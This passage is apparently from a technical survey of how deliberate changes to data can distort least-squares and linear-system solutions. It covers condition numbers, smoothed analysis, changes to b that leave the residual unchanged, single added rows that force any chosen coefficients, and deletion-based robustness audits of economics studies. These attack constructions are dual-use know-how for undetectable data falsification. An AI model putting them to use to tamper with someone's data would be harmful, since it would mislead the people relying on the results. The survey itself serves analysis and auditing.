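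Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, give a 3×3 matrix pair whose only eigenvalue is 2. Adding 10⁻¹⁶ to five entries moves that eigenvalue to −1 and creates two infinite ones. They think the probabilistic analysis gives some intuition for why the solver behaves well but doesn't establish that it is reliable, even without an attacker, because rounding errors are not random.

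### Smoothed analysis and the order of moves

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why algorithms with bad worst cases often work well in practice. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks any data, and random noise then changes the data slightly. For a condition number κ, Cucker and colleagues average ln κ over random data near a, then take the largest such average over all data a.

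Spielman and Teng (2002), in *Smoothed analysis of algorithms*, report a theorem for square matrices that they proved with Arvind Sankar. Take any n×n matrix and add independent normal noise of standard deviation s to every entry. For every t > 0, the smallest singular value σₙ of the result satisfies

Probability(1/σₙ > t) < 1.823√n/(ts).

If random noise with a spectral norm of 0.1% of ‖A‖ is added to a 1000 × 1000 matrix A, the condition number κ of the resulting matrix is below about 4 × 10⁸ with a probability of 99%, even if A is singular. Double-precision arithmetic would then give about seven correct digits for the changed system.

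In *The condition number of a randomly perturbed matrix*, Tao and Vu (2007) prove a similar result for integer matrices when the noise is discrete instead of normal, such as adding 1 or −1 to each entry at random. Their constants are less precise. They also allow some entries to have no noise, since a zero in a matrix is often exact. Their informal description of noise includes errors "due to both humans and machines", but the theorem requires random errors, so it does not cover errors that a person chooses.

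Cucker and colleagues use the word "adversarial" for a kind of random noise. Its density can become infinite at the original data, so the noise tends to stay closer to the adversary's bad choice of data than uniform noise does. They show that the average of ln κ is still bounded, though the bound gets worse as the noise becomes more concentrated. The noise is equally likely in every direction, and the adversary cannot choose which one it takes.

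None of these guarantees holds if the adversary acts after the noise is added. Suppose A has rank n − 1 and the noise makes it invertible. The noisy matrix's σₙ is then typically about s, while the spectral norm of the noise is about 2√n s. An adversary who sees the noisy matrix can make it singular again by subtracting σₙuₙvₙᵀ. For n = 1000, the spectral norm of this change is about 1/63 of the noise's, or 0.0016% of ‖A‖ in the example above.

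Smoothed analysis therefore fits a case where someone designs a bad problem but random errors, such as those from instruments, are added before anyone solves it. It doesn't fit an attacker who alters the data after they are recorded, because the random errors are already part of A and b. The worst-case bounds then apply to the data as recorded.

### Adding noise on purpose

The person solving the problem can also add random noise after any deliberate changes to the data. Epperly and colleagues point out that smoothed analysis then becomes a tool for designing algorithms. Adding the noise also removes doubt about whether the errors are random, since the algorithm draws them itself.

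Chenakkod, Dereziński and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Conditioned Oblivious Perturbations in Linear Space*, construct noise for this purpose. A perturbation is oblivious if one random recipe works for every matrix fixed in advance. Normally distributed noise meets this definition but requires n² random numbers, while their recipe needs only about n. It adds a dense matrix, whose rows and columns get random signs, to a sparse random matrix.

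For a fixed noise level and failure probability, a matrix with random noise added has a condition number of at most a constant times n. An algorithm based on this bound solves Ax = b to a relative backward error of ε in time proportional to n² log(n)/ε, with 90% probability. For moderate ε and large n, this is faster than the best known methods that solve the system directly.

The guarantee holds only if whoever supplied A did not know the noise. An adversary who can predict the noise εR, perhaps because the program always starts its random number generator from the same seed, can choose a singular matrix B and submit A = B − εR. Adding the noise then produces B.

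Even unpredictable noise protects the calculation more than the solution, because when κ is large, x can be far off even if the backward error is small. Epperly and colleagues warn that noise large enough to substantially improve the condition number may also substantially change the solution.

Added noise can still weaken an attack that relies on a nearly singular matrix. The attack that lowered σ₂ to 0.1 in the large regression produced the coefficients (21, −19). If the victim then adds independent noise of standard deviation 0.001 to every entry, σ₂² roughly doubles, and the difference between the coefficients falls from 40 to about 20, give or take 7. The true difference is 0.4, so the coefficients are still useless. The same noise has almost no effect on the smaller attack that turned (1.2, 0.8) into (1.9, 0.1), because that attack leaves σ₂ at about 10.

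## Attacks on one coefficient, on predictions and on residual checks

A bound on ‖x̂ − x‖ limits how far the whole solution can move. The worst case is different if an attacker wants to change one coefficient or the model's predictions, or needs the altered data to pass a check on the residual. Some coefficients barely respond to data changes that greatly alter others, and predictions on the original rows are often much harder to move than coefficients. Checking the residual is a poor way to detect tampering, because the change to b that moves the solution most leaves the residual unchanged.

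### The worst change for one coefficient

Suppose the attacker wants to move the number cᵀx, where c is a fixed vector. With c = (1, 0), the target is the first of two coefficients, and with c = (1, −1) it is their difference. The calculation that produced the sensitivity matrix M covers this case. If ‖E‖_F² + ‖f‖² ≤ δ², the furthest that cᵀx can move is, to first order,

δ√(cᵀMc),

and some allowed change attains it. Arioli, Baboulin and Gratton (2004), in *Partial condition numbers for linear least squares problems*, derive the same quantity in the form

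√(‖r‖²‖(AᵀA)⁻¹c‖² + (‖x‖² + 1)‖(A†)ᵀc‖²)

and call it a partial condition number. One of their examples is satellite positioning. A GPS receiver solves for its three coordinates together with other unknowns such as the drift of its clock, but the user only needs the coordinates to be accurate. If there are several target quantities, with their weight vectors as the columns of a matrix L, the partial condition number is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of LᵀML. Diao (2016), in *Mixed and componentwise condition numbers for a linear function of the solution*, extends the idea to problems where x must also satisfy some equations exactly.

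A target is vulnerable mainly when c has a sizeable component along a vᵢ with a small singular value. In the 3×2 example with b = (1, 0, 1), the partial condition numbers are 1.7 for x₁ and 10,001 for x₂, as already found from M, so small changes can seriously distort x₂ but not x₁.

In the regression with 10,000 rows and two correlated columns, both coefficients are equally vulnerable, but their sum is safe. The table gives the largest movement per unit of change in A, with b fixed.

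| Target | c | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | 1.43 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 0.016 |

A change to the data that would make the separate coefficients meaningless poses little risk to someone who only needs the joint effect of the two columns.

In one example, Arioli and colleagues fit ten readings, for s from 11 to 20, with a combination of 1, 1/s, 1/s² and 1/s³ whose four coefficients all equal 1. A relative change in the readings b can grow by a factor of 450 in the first coefficient and 1.4 million in the last.

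Some of the larger differences in sensitivity between coefficients in this literature come from measuring each coefficient's movement relative to its own size. In another of their examples, the relative partial condition number for changes in A is 1.22 for the third coefficient and 10²⁴ for the first two together. But the third coefficient is 10⁸ and the others are 10⁻⁸, which accounts for 16 of the 24 orders of magnitude. *Statistical estimates for the conditioning of linear least squares problems*, by Baboulin, Gratton and colleagues, reports relative sensitivities from 10² to 10⁸ in a test problem with 2,496 coefficients, where the figure for the whole solution is 2,500. The coefficients were constructed to range from 1 to about 6 million, which explains most of the spread. The differences would be much smaller for an attacker who wants to move a coefficient by a given amount instead of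 a given percentage.

### Standard errors as worst-case bounds

If only b can change, the partial condition number of a coefficient is the length of the corresponding row of A†. Baboulin, Dongarra and colleagues (2007), in *Computing the Conditioning of the Components of a Linear Least Squares Solution*, show that this number equals the coefficient's standard error divided by s when the errors in b are independent and have the same standard deviation s. Most regression programs print the standard error, which describes how much random errors in b typically move a coefficient.

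A chosen change of length s to b can therefore move a coefficient by one standard error, however many rows there are. In the large regression, where s = 1, such a change alters each reading by about 0.01 on average. The vector of random errors has length about s√m, and a chosen change of that length can move the coefficient by √m standard errors, or 100 in this regression.

Baboulin and colleagues apply the formula to ten days of satellite measurements of the Earth's gravity, with about 166,000 observations and 2,597 coefficients. The relative sensitivities range from 10² to 10⁸, and the coefficients that describe finer detail are generally more sensitive.

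They also repeat a calculation of the masses of planets from 129 observations, which Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1820. The unknown that determines the mass of Uranus has a standard error about 35 times that of the unknown for Jupiter, so they conclude that the result for Jupiter is extremely reliable and the one for Uranus is not. Laplace's data give a Sun 1,070 times as heavy as Jupiter and 17,918 times as heavy as Uranus, while the modern values are 1,048 and 22,992. The estimate for Jupiter is much closer, but it is wrong by about ten of its own standard errors, so something other than random errors in b must have affected it. Errors in A or in the model can make a coefficient wrong even when it has low sensitivity to b.

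We can also express the damage from a change in A in standard errors. The residual term moves x along vₙ by δ‖r‖/σₙ². The standard error in that direction, with s estimated from the residual as ‖r‖/√(m − n), is ‖r‖/(σₙ√(m − n)). Dividing one by the other gives

δ√(m − n)/σₙ

standard errors. In the 3×2 example, a change of 10⁻⁴ moves x₂ by 1, but the standard error of x₂ is 100, so a careful analyst would not have trusted x₂ in the first place. In the large regression, a change of size 1 moves the solution by about ten standard errors. Error bars therefore give much less protection when there are many rows.

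### Side effects and larger changes

The smallest change to the data that moves one coefficient by a given amount usually moves others as well. In the large regression, the change that raises x₁ most also lowers x₂ by almost the same amount. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) attacked single coefficients in a regression on stock-index returns by adding a data point, and two of the other coefficients changed considerably. They therefore also studied an attacker who tries to keep the other coefficients nearly fixed.

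For small changes to existing data, the smallest change that moves the solution by d has size approximately √(dᵀM⁻¹d). To raise x₁ by 0.01 in the large regression, the attacker needs a change in A of size 0.014 if x₂ is free to move, but 0.62 if x₂ must stay where it is. An attacker who wants only one coefficient to look different therefore needs a change 44 times as large, because moving x₁ alone also changes the sum x₁ + x₂, which is hard to move.

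These figures are first-order, so a coefficient that looks safe may not be safe from larger changes. Li and colleagues consider rank-one changes E to A, with a budget that limits the Frobenius norm of E. When the budget is below σₙ, they have no closed formula for the best attack on one coefficient. They instead write E as a column times a row and improve the two factors in turn, which is certain to approach a critical point but may miss the best attack. When the budget exceeds σₙ, the attacker can move both the coefficient and the whole solution without limit.

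This applies even to x₁ in the 3×2 example. With b fixed, its partial condition number is 1.4, which suggests that doubling x₁ from 1 to 2 would take a change in A of about 0.7. But an attacker who does not care about x₂ can force the solution (2, 1000) with a change of 0.01005, just above σ₂ = 0.01. When the size of the change is near σₙ, the solution can move very far along a direction close to vₙ, so even a small component of that direction along x₁ is enough to double x₁.

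### Predictions on old and new rows

The model's predictions for the original rows are the entries of Ax, and an attack changes them by A(x̂ − x). Their movement along a unit vector w is wᵀA(x̂ − x), which is the same problem as before with c = Aᵀw. The worst amplification is therefore the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AMAᵀ. Since Aᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ, the vector uᵢ is an eigenvector of this matrix, with the eigenvalue

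σᵢ²(‖r‖²/σᵢ⁴ + (‖x‖² + 1)/σᵢ²) = ‖r‖²/σᵢ² + ‖x‖² + 1.

This is largest for i = n, so the worst amplification is

√(‖r‖²/σₙ² + ‖x‖² + 1).

The formula for the coefficients contains ‖r‖/σₙ², but the formula for the predictions contains only ‖r‖/σₙ, because the largest errors in x are along vₙ and A multiplies their length by σₙ. If the fit is perfect, σₙ disappears from the formula for the predictions, so nearly dependent columns do not by themselves make the predictions sensitive.

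For the 3×2 example with b fixed, the amplification is about 100 for predictions and 10,000 for coefficients. The single-entry attack with ε = 10⁻⁶ moves x₂ by 0.01 and changes the predictions for the original rows from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.0001, 0), a movement of 100ε.

The victim usually sees slightly different numbers, the fitted values (A + E)x̂ for the altered rows. With b fixed, these equal b − r̂, so they change by exactly as much as the residual does. Grcar points out that his estimate of the residual's sensitivity therefore applies to them too. That estimate also contains 1/σₙ only once.

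Predictions for new rows can be far more sensitive than those for the original rows. The prediction for a new row a is aᵀx, and its worst amplification is √(aᵀMa). In the 3×2 example, no original row has a second entry above 0.01, so an error in x₂ hardly changes their predictions. For a new row (1, 1), the same attack changes the prediction from 1 to 1.01, a change of 10,000ε. The full error in the coefficients shows up in predictions for rows with a large component along vₙ.

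The large regression shows why a test on held-out data may miss this. An attack of size 1 changes the coefficients from (1.2, 0.8) to (1.9, 0.1). They still add up to 2, so the prediction for a row with two equal entries stays the same. For other rows, the prediction changes by 0.7 times the difference between the entries, which has a standard deviation of only 0.14 in the original data. The mean squared prediction error rises from 1 to about 1.01 if the test data come from the same source, but to almost 2 if the two columns are uncorrelated in later data.

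Extrapolation has the same effect. In the early-clock regression, a change in b of length 0.1 can move the line's height at time t by

0.1√(1/3 + (t − 11)²/2).

This grows from 0.058 at time 11 to 0.64 at time 20. To judge how vulnerable a prediction is, one should calculate the sensitivity for the rows on which the model will be used, which may be very different from the rows used to fit it.

### Changes that the residual does not reveal

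Large residuals are a common sign of bad data. However, suppose an attacker adds f = Az to b, where z is any vector, so that f lies in the column space of A. The new solution is

x̂ = A†(b + Az) = x + z,

because A†A is the identity matrix. The new residual is

b + Az − A(x + z) = b − Ax = r.

Every entry of the residual stays the same whatever the size of z, so no test that uses only the residuals can detect the change. The standard errors that a program estimates from A and ‖r‖ also stay the same.

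An attacker can leave the residual unchanged without reducing the damage. The worst change f to b, which moves x by ‖f‖/σₙ, points along uₙ and so lies in the column space. The most effective f for a single target cᵀx is a multiple of (A†)ᵀc, which is also in the column space.

In the early-clock regression, the readings 1, 4 and 4 have an upward trend of 1.5 per unit of time. If someone changes them to 2.5, 4 and 2.5, the fitted line is flat, with height 3, and the residual is still (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Other statistics can change, such as the fraction of the variance that the line explains, which falls from 75% to zero. But data that never had a trend would look the same, so without the original readings nothing suggests that someone removed one.

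With random errors, by contrast, only a fraction n/m of the squared length falls in the column space on average, and the rest goes into the residual. In the large regression, additional random errors in b of total length 100 would move the coefficients by about 0.1 and raise ‖r‖ from 100 to about 141. A chosen change of the same length can move the coefficients by 10 and leave ‖r‖ at 100. A residual check is therefore good at detecting random errors, which do little harm here, but can completely miss a much more harmful deliberate change.

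In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that this weakness affects power-grid state estimation, which infers the condition of an electricity network from meter readings.

A change in A generally does alter the residual, but often by very little. Since x̂ gives the shortest residual for the altered data, ‖r̂‖ cannot exceed the length of b + f − (A + E)x, which is at most ‖r‖ + ‖f‖ + ‖E‖‖x‖. The same argument with the two problems exchanged limits how far the norm can fall, so

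|‖r̂‖ − ‖r‖| ≤ ‖f‖ + ‖E‖ · max(‖x‖, ‖x̂‖).

This bound holds for changes of any size, and σₙ does not appear in it. When σₙ is small, a small change in A can therefore move x a long way while the length of the residual stays almost the same, unless the solution before or after the change is very long.

In the 3×2 example, the change of about 10⁻⁴ that forces the solution (1, 1) shifts x by 100% but lowers the residual norm by only 0.005%, from 1 to 0.99995. The residual vector moves by 1% of its length, but nearly all of that movement is perpendicular to r, so it hardly affects the norm. The victim cannot measure the movement without the original residual.

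In the large regression, the attack that turns (1.2, 0.8) into (1.9, 0.1) lowers the residual norm by about 0.8%. If the errors are normally distributed, the norm would vary by about 0.7% between samples even without an attack. A check for unusually large residuals would pass the altered data, which fit slightly better than the originals.

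## Changes confined to a few rows or entries

Someone who falsifies data can often change only part of it. A clinic can submit false records only for its own patients, and a clerk may be able to delete records but not edit them. Normwise bounds cover every change up to a given size, wherever it falls, including changes these people cannot make, so they can greatly overstate the danger.

### Percentage limits on each entry

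Suppose the attacker can change each entry of A by at most a fraction ε of its own size, so that zeros stay zero. Rounding errors in the data obey a limit of this kind, because a computer stores every number with about the same relative accuracy. Let |A| be the matrix whose entries are the absolute values of those of A. For a square system, the identity x̂ − x = −A⁻¹Ex̂ gives, to first order,

|x̂ − x| ≤ ε|A⁻¹||A||x|

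in every component. The attacker can attain this limit for any one component xᵢ by changing every entry of A by the full fraction ε. Only the signs need care: the change in row j and column k must have the opposite sign to the product of xₖ and the entry of A⁻¹ in row i and column j.

Skeel's condition number is the norm of the matrix |A⁻¹||A|. Rump (1999), in *Ill-Conditionedness Needs Not Be Componentwise Near to Ill-Posedness for Least Squares Problems*, writes it as cond(A) and quotes the bound

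‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ ≤ ε cond(A)/(1 − ε cond(A)),

which is the normwise bound with cond(A) in place of κ.

κ and cond(A) can be very different. For A = diag(1, 10⁻⁶), κ is a million, and setting the second diagonal entry to zero, a change of one millionth of ‖A‖, makes the matrix singular. But |A⁻¹||A| is the identity matrix, so cond(A) is 1, and changing both diagonal entries by 0.1% changes each component of x by about 0.1%. The large κ comes only from the units of the second equation. Multiplying that equation by a million lowers κ to 1 but doesn't change cond(A), which row scaling never affects.

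A percentage limit on each entry helps less when the columns are nearly parallel. For the line through two early-clock readings, 1 at time 10 and 4 at time 12, cond(A) is about 121 and κ is about 123. Even so, changing every entry by up to 0.1% moves this particular solution by at most 2.4%, compared with 14.0% for the worst normwise change of 0.1%. The normwise attacker can concentrate the change on the column of ones, changing each one by about 1%, which the limit on each entry prevents. If the ones are exact and only the times can change by 0.1%, the solution moves by at most 1.3%.

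For least squares, the weight matrix G = rpᵀ − qxᵀ from the derivation of M gives the first-order effect of each entry of A on wᵀx. If each entry can change by at most a fraction ε of its value, wᵀx can move by at most ε times the sum of |Gᵢⱼ||Aᵢⱼ|. In the 3×2 example with b = (1, 0, 1), the only nonzero weights for x₂ are 10,000 and −100, both for entries of A that are zero. An attacker who can change entries only by a percentage therefore cannot move x₂, although the normwise condition number of this problem is at least 10,000. The data in this example are both sparse (mostly zeros) and badly scaled, and Diao warns that normwise condition numbers can severely overestimate errors in either case.

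### Sensitive data that are far from singular

Ill-conditioned matrices are close to rank deficient under a normwise measure. The entrywise distance shows whether they are also close entry by entry. It is the smallest fraction α such that changing each entry of A by at most α of its size can make A rank deficient. It is at most 1, since a 100% change can turn every entry into zero.

For square matrices, the answer is a qualified yes. Let ρ be the smallest cond(A) achievable by rescaling the columns. Rump showed that the entrywise distance lies between 1/ρ and about 5.8n/ρ. With 1,000 unknowns, these limits differ by a factor of about 5,800. A much better general formula is unlikely to be practical, because Svatopluk Poljak and Jiří Rohn proved that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard.

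For least squares, the connection can fail completely. Rump gives a matrix with the rows

(0, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 1), (0, 1, h), (−1, −1, 1),

where h is small but not zero. The first and third columns almost cancel, and replacing h by zero makes the matrix rank deficient. That is a tiny change in norm but a 100% change in the entry. No smaller percentage is enough, because the determinant of the top three rows is the single product −h, which stays nonzero as long as none of its factors becomes zero.

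The solution is nevertheless very sensitive to percentage changes. With h = 0.001 and b = (1, 0, 0, 0), x₁ is about 333. Lowering the last entry of the fourth row by one part in a million raises x₁ by 0.17%, a relative change almost 1,700 times as large. So the owner of the data cannot conclude that the solution is safe just because nobody could make the matrix rank deficient by changing its entries by, say, 50%.

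Unlike in the square case, an attacker who wants to make a 4×3 matrix rank deficient has to make all four of its 3×3 submatrices singular at once. As a partial remedy, Rump also proves that if A has no zero entries and its largest entry is φ times its smallest in absolute value, the entrywise distance is between 1/cond(A) and φ(mn)^(3/4)/cond(A).

The connection can also fail for a symmetric matrix if the changes must be symmetric. Rump notes that the inverse can then be sensitive to small percentage changes even though no such change comes close to making the matrix singular.

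The way the matrix is built can also restrict the changes. A Toeplitz matrix has the same number along each diagonal. Such a matrix arises when the columns are delayed copies of one signal, so falsifying one reading changes a whole diagonal. Diao and Yang Sun study these matrices in total least squares, which fits a model by correcting A as well as b. They prove that the entrywise condition numbers for Toeplitz changes are no larger than those for unrestricted changes, and recommend using the Toeplitz condition numbers for such data.

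The restriction does not always help. The matrix with rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) is symmetric and Toeplitz, and so is the smallest change that makes it singular, which sets all four entries to 0.995.

### Altering a few existing rows

If an attacker can change only some of the rows, and the change has Frobenius norm at most δ, the largest possible change in wᵀx is, to first order, δ times the Frobenius norm of the corresponding rows of the weight matrix G.

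In the 3×2 example, almost all the weight is in one row, so an attacker with access to that row can do nearly as much damage as one with access to all the data. The normwise bound is therefore close to the damage that attacker can do. In the regression with 10,000 rows and two correlated columns, the weight of a row is nearly proportional to its residual. An attacker who can alter only one row with a residual of 2 can move the solution by about 0.02 per unit of change, compared with 1.01 for an attacker who can alter all the data.

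Access to a few well-chosen rows is much more useful. If the residuals are normally distributed, the 100 rows with the largest residuals carry 8% of the squared weight. An attacker who can change only these rows, 1% of the data, can still achieve about 29% of the worst-case effect with the same total budget. The changes are more visible, though, because each altered row has to move by about 0.1 instead of 0.01 when δ = 1.

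### Adding one row

Now suppose the attacker leaves the existing data alone and adds a row aᵀ with the reading β. The new normal equations are

(AᵀA + aaᵀ)x̂ = Aᵀb + aβ.

Let γ = β − aᵀx be the amount by which the new reading misses the old fit. Subtracting (AᵀA + aaᵀ)x from both sides gives (AᵀA + aaᵀ)(x̂ − x) = aγ. Solving this for x̂ − x gives

x̂ − x = (AᵀA)⁻¹aγ/(1 + h), where h = aᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹a.

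This formula is exact for rows of any size. The number h is large when the existing rows contain little information in the direction of a.

One added row is enough to force any solution. To move x by a chosen vector d, the attacker can use

a = AᵀAd/‖Ad‖ and β = aᵀx + 2‖Ad‖,

which makes h equal to 1 and x̂ − x equal to d. In the large regression, adding the row (7.07, −7.07) with the reading 22.6 turns the coefficients (1.2, 0.8) into (1.9, 0.1). One row among 10,001 does as much as the earlier attack that altered every row slightly. But the new row has length 25, while the total size of the earlier change was about 1.

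Such a row would also be easy to spot, because its entries are seven standard deviations from the mean and have opposite signs, although the two columns have a correlation of 0.99. If the attacker has to keep both the difference between the two entries and the reading's residual from the old fit within three standard deviations of zero, the same shift takes about 120 added rows, just over 1% of the data.

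Li and colleagues limit the length of the whole added row, including its reading, to η. They find the exact largest and smallest values that the attacker can give to one coefficient xᵢ. In the notation used here, these are

xᵢ + (η²/2)(−pᵀKx ± √(pᵀKp(1 + xᵀKx))),

where p is the i-th column of (AᵀA)⁻¹ and K = (I + η²(AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹. Finding them looks like a hard problem because the quantity to optimize is a ratio of two quadratic functions and is not convex. A change of variables turns it into an eigenvalue problem in which exactly one eigenvalue is negative and one is positive, and these give the two extremes.

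Suppose we fit a line through the origin to 100 points with y = x, half at x = −1 and half at x = 1. The slope is 1. With η = 10, the formula gives a lowest possible slope of 0.32, which the attacker reaches by adding the point (8.1, −5.9). The normwise theory gives no limit for a change of the same size to the existing column, because the column has length 10 and the attacker could reduce it to zero. Adding a row cannot make independent columns dependent, because it cannot reduce the singular values of A.

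Li and colleagues tried their method on 536 days of returns from the Istanbul Stock Exchange, which they predicted from seven other stock indexes. The optimal added row changed the chosen coefficient much more than the best of 10,000 random rows of the same length. In another test, a row of length 1 brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others essentially unchanged. This is expected, since a single row can force any solution if it is long enough.

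The rank-one changes they study include altering one entry, row or column of the existing matrix, so the harm done by the worst rank-one change is an upper bound for all of these attacks. The bound may be loose, because the worst rank-one change usually alters every row. In their tests, improving the two factors of E in turn found changes that did more harm than those found by gradient descent, especially when the budget was close to σₙ, and it converged several orders of magnitude faster.

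### Deleting rows

The same algebra gives the effect of deleting a row aᵢᵀ with residual rᵢ:

x̂ − x = −(AᵀA)⁻¹aᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹aᵢ.

Statisticians call hᵢ the leverage of the row. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to n. Deleting a row does a lot of harm if the row has both a large residual and a direction that matters for the target, or if its leverage is close to 1. A row with leverage 1 is the only source of information about some combination of coefficients, so deleting it leaves the matrix rank deficient.

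If the matrix is a single column of 100 ones, and half the readings b are 2 and half are 0, the least squares solution is the average, x = 1, and the residuals are ±1. Deleting a row with b = 2 lowers x by 1/99, or about 0.010.

To apply the normwise estimate, we treat the deletion as replacing the row and its reading with zeros, a change of size √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. The sensitivity matrix is the single number M = 100/100² + 2/100 = 0.03, so the estimated worst-case change in x is 2.24 × √0.03 = 0.39, which is 38 times the true effect.

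Most of the discrepancy arises because the estimate covers changes of the same size spread over all 100 rows. A factor of two comes from the linear approximation. Shrinking a row and its reading by a factor 1 − t multiplies the row's weight in the fit by (1 − t)², and extending the initial slope to t = 1 predicts twice the true loss of weight. The estimate gets worse with more rows, because the effect of a deletion falls as 1/m and the estimate only as 1/√m. For 10,000 rows, the estimate is about 390 times too high.

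When someone deletes a whole set of rows, the exact change is

x̂ − x = −(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹ Σ rᵢaᵢ,

where the sum runs over the deleted rows and A_S contains the rows that remain. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, start from this identity. If the set is small and removes little of the information in A, we can replace A_S by A. Each row then has a fixed score for a target cᵀx,

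ψᵢ = cᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹aᵢrᵢ,

and the target falls by the sum of the scores of the deleted rows. To do the most harm, the attacker deletes the rows with the largest scores.

To first order, deleting k rows moves the target by at most √k robust standard errors, where "robust" means that the standard error allows the size of the errors to vary between rows. This is because the squares of all the scores add up to the square of that standard error, and the sum of any k scores is at most √k times the square root of the sum of their squares. Adding a row has no such limit, so an attacker who can only delete records is far weaker than one who can invent them.

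In the large regression, deleting 100 typical rows changes A by a matrix of norm about 14. This exceeds σ₂ = 10, so Wedin's theorem no longer applies. But if the columns and residuals are normally distributed, the most harmful 100 deletions move the coefficients by only about 0.4, which is still enough to reverse their order, from (1.2, 0.8) to about (0.9, 1.1).

### How few rows can reverse a finding

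Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, applied these scores to published studies in economics to find out whether a small part of the data was responsible for a study's conclusion. Trying every subset is impractical. With 400 rows, there are about a billion ways to remove four, which would take 33 years at one regression per second. Their method sorts the scores, removes the rows with the largest ones and runs the regression once more. This last regression gives the actual effect of removing those rows, whatever the error in the approximation.

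One of the studies measured the effect of small loans on business profits in about 16,500 Mexican households. The estimated effect was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4. That household had a score of 4.95 and accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error, so removing it also reduced the standard error to 3.19. The original estimate was not significantly different from zero, so the change of sign means little. Removing 15 households had a more worrying result, a significant positive effect of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55.

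Another study used a lottery in Oregon that gave some low-income adults access to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. About 23,700 people answered questions on seven health outcomes. Winning the lottery raised the share who reported good health or better by 3.9 percentage points, almost five standard errors. Reversing this result required removing 286 people, or 1.2%. For most of the outcomes, removing about 0.5% was enough. One result lost statistical significance after removing 11 people, though it was initially only 2.4 standard errors from zero.

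Broderick and colleagues show why a coefficient with a small standard error can still change substantially when an attacker removes a small fraction of the rows. More data shrink the standard error but not the change caused by removing a fixed fraction. This change equals √m standard errors times a factor that depends mainly on the fraction removed, where m is the number of rows. For 1% of the rows, the factor is 0.027 if the scores are normally distributed, and it cannot exceed 0.0995. With 23,000 rows, removing 1% can therefore move a coefficient by about four standard errors, even if the model is correct and there are no outliers.

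*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) attributes the fragile results it examined to heavy-tailed responses, meaning a few extreme values, or to correlated rows. In Nightlights, a study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships, the influential rows came from only a few countries and years. Using Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals, raised the number of removals needed by over 50% in Nightlights and by a factor of two to six in a study of cash transfers in Mexico.

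These two explanations are compatible because they concern different numbers of rows. In well-behaved data, each score is only a few times 1/√m of a standard error, so removing a handful of rows has little effect. But 1% of a large data set is many rows, and removing them can have a larger effect. If removing five rows out of several thousand can reverse a result, something about those rows probably needs explaining, but if it takes 200 out of 20,000, there may be nothing wrong with the data.

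### Proving that no smaller set exists

Sorting the scores can show that a result is fragile but not that it is safe, because it may miss a smaller set of rows whose deletion would change the result. This risk is greatest when the deleted rows supply most of the information in some direction. The matrix A_SᵀA_S is then close to singular, and deleting the rows together changes the result far more than their separate scores suggest.

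*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) regresses house values in 506 census tracts around Boston on the share of land zoned for large lots and the crime rate. An improved method that recomputes the scores after every deletion had to remove 90% of the tracts to cancel the effect of zoning. Removing only the 27% of tracts with any land zoned for large lots is enough, because the zoning column then contains only zeros. The individual scores of these tracts are small because the fit follows them closely.

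Moitra and Rohatgi also compute lower bounds on the number of deletions needed. To simplify the computation, they let the attacker remove fractions of rows, which can only reduce that number. When they controlled for the number of rooms and access to highways instead of crime, removing about 38 tracts cancelled the zoning effect, and they proved that at least 22.4 had to be removed. Over all 156 ordered pairs of variables, they determined the number to within a factor of two in 116 cases. Some results depended on fewer than ten tracts, while others held even when more than half were removed.

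Their exact algorithm takes time of order m raised to a power proportional to n³, which is impractical for more than a few columns. They also show that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) used general optimization software and got better results than earlier methods, but still found it hard to rule out small sets once there were three or more columns.

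The algorithms of Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid this barrier by accepting a gap between the upper and lower limits. They compute the first-order effect exactly by sorting the scores, then bound the error from replacing A_S by A. Their limits hold for any data, and are close together if the data are well behaved and the number of deletions is not too large. Columns that mark membership in a category, such as a country, need special treatment, because deleting every row in a small category leaves a column of zeros. In Nightlights, more than 200 of the 209 columns are of this type.

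The table gives some of their results. The Oregon regressions use the lottery to estimate the effect of actually having insurance.

| Regression | Rows | Columns | Deletions that reverse the sign | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightlights | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households (most fragile of three) | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, poor households (most robust of three) | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 |
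| Oregon, good health or better | 23,361 | 18 | 257 | 77 |
| Oregon, days without bad health | 21,881 | 18 | 72 | 21 |

The limits are equal for the most fragile result and differ by a factor of about three to four in the other rows. Someone who deletes records needs only the fourth column and can usually get it by sorting the scores. The owner of the data needs the last column, which is much harder to compute.

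Harmful sets are also getting easier to find in large datasets. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a method that handles millions of rows on a single processor thread, usually in less time than fitting the original model. The paper acknowledges that someone could use the method to choose which records to add or remove to steer an estimate. It recommends openness as the remedy, on the grounds that the sensitivity exists whether or not anyone measures it.

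## Experiments with deliberately chosen changes

Liu and colleagues used an optimizer to choose harmful changes to A, then solved the altered problems with seven different solvers. One attack maximizes the error on test data and the other maximizes κ. They conclude that maximizing κ does more harm to a direct solver, while maximizing the error does more harm to iterative solvers. Their results do not support the conclusion about direct solvers, because the error-maximizing attack moved the solution farther in every reported case but one, and in that case the optimizer had failed to find the maximum.

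### The two attacks

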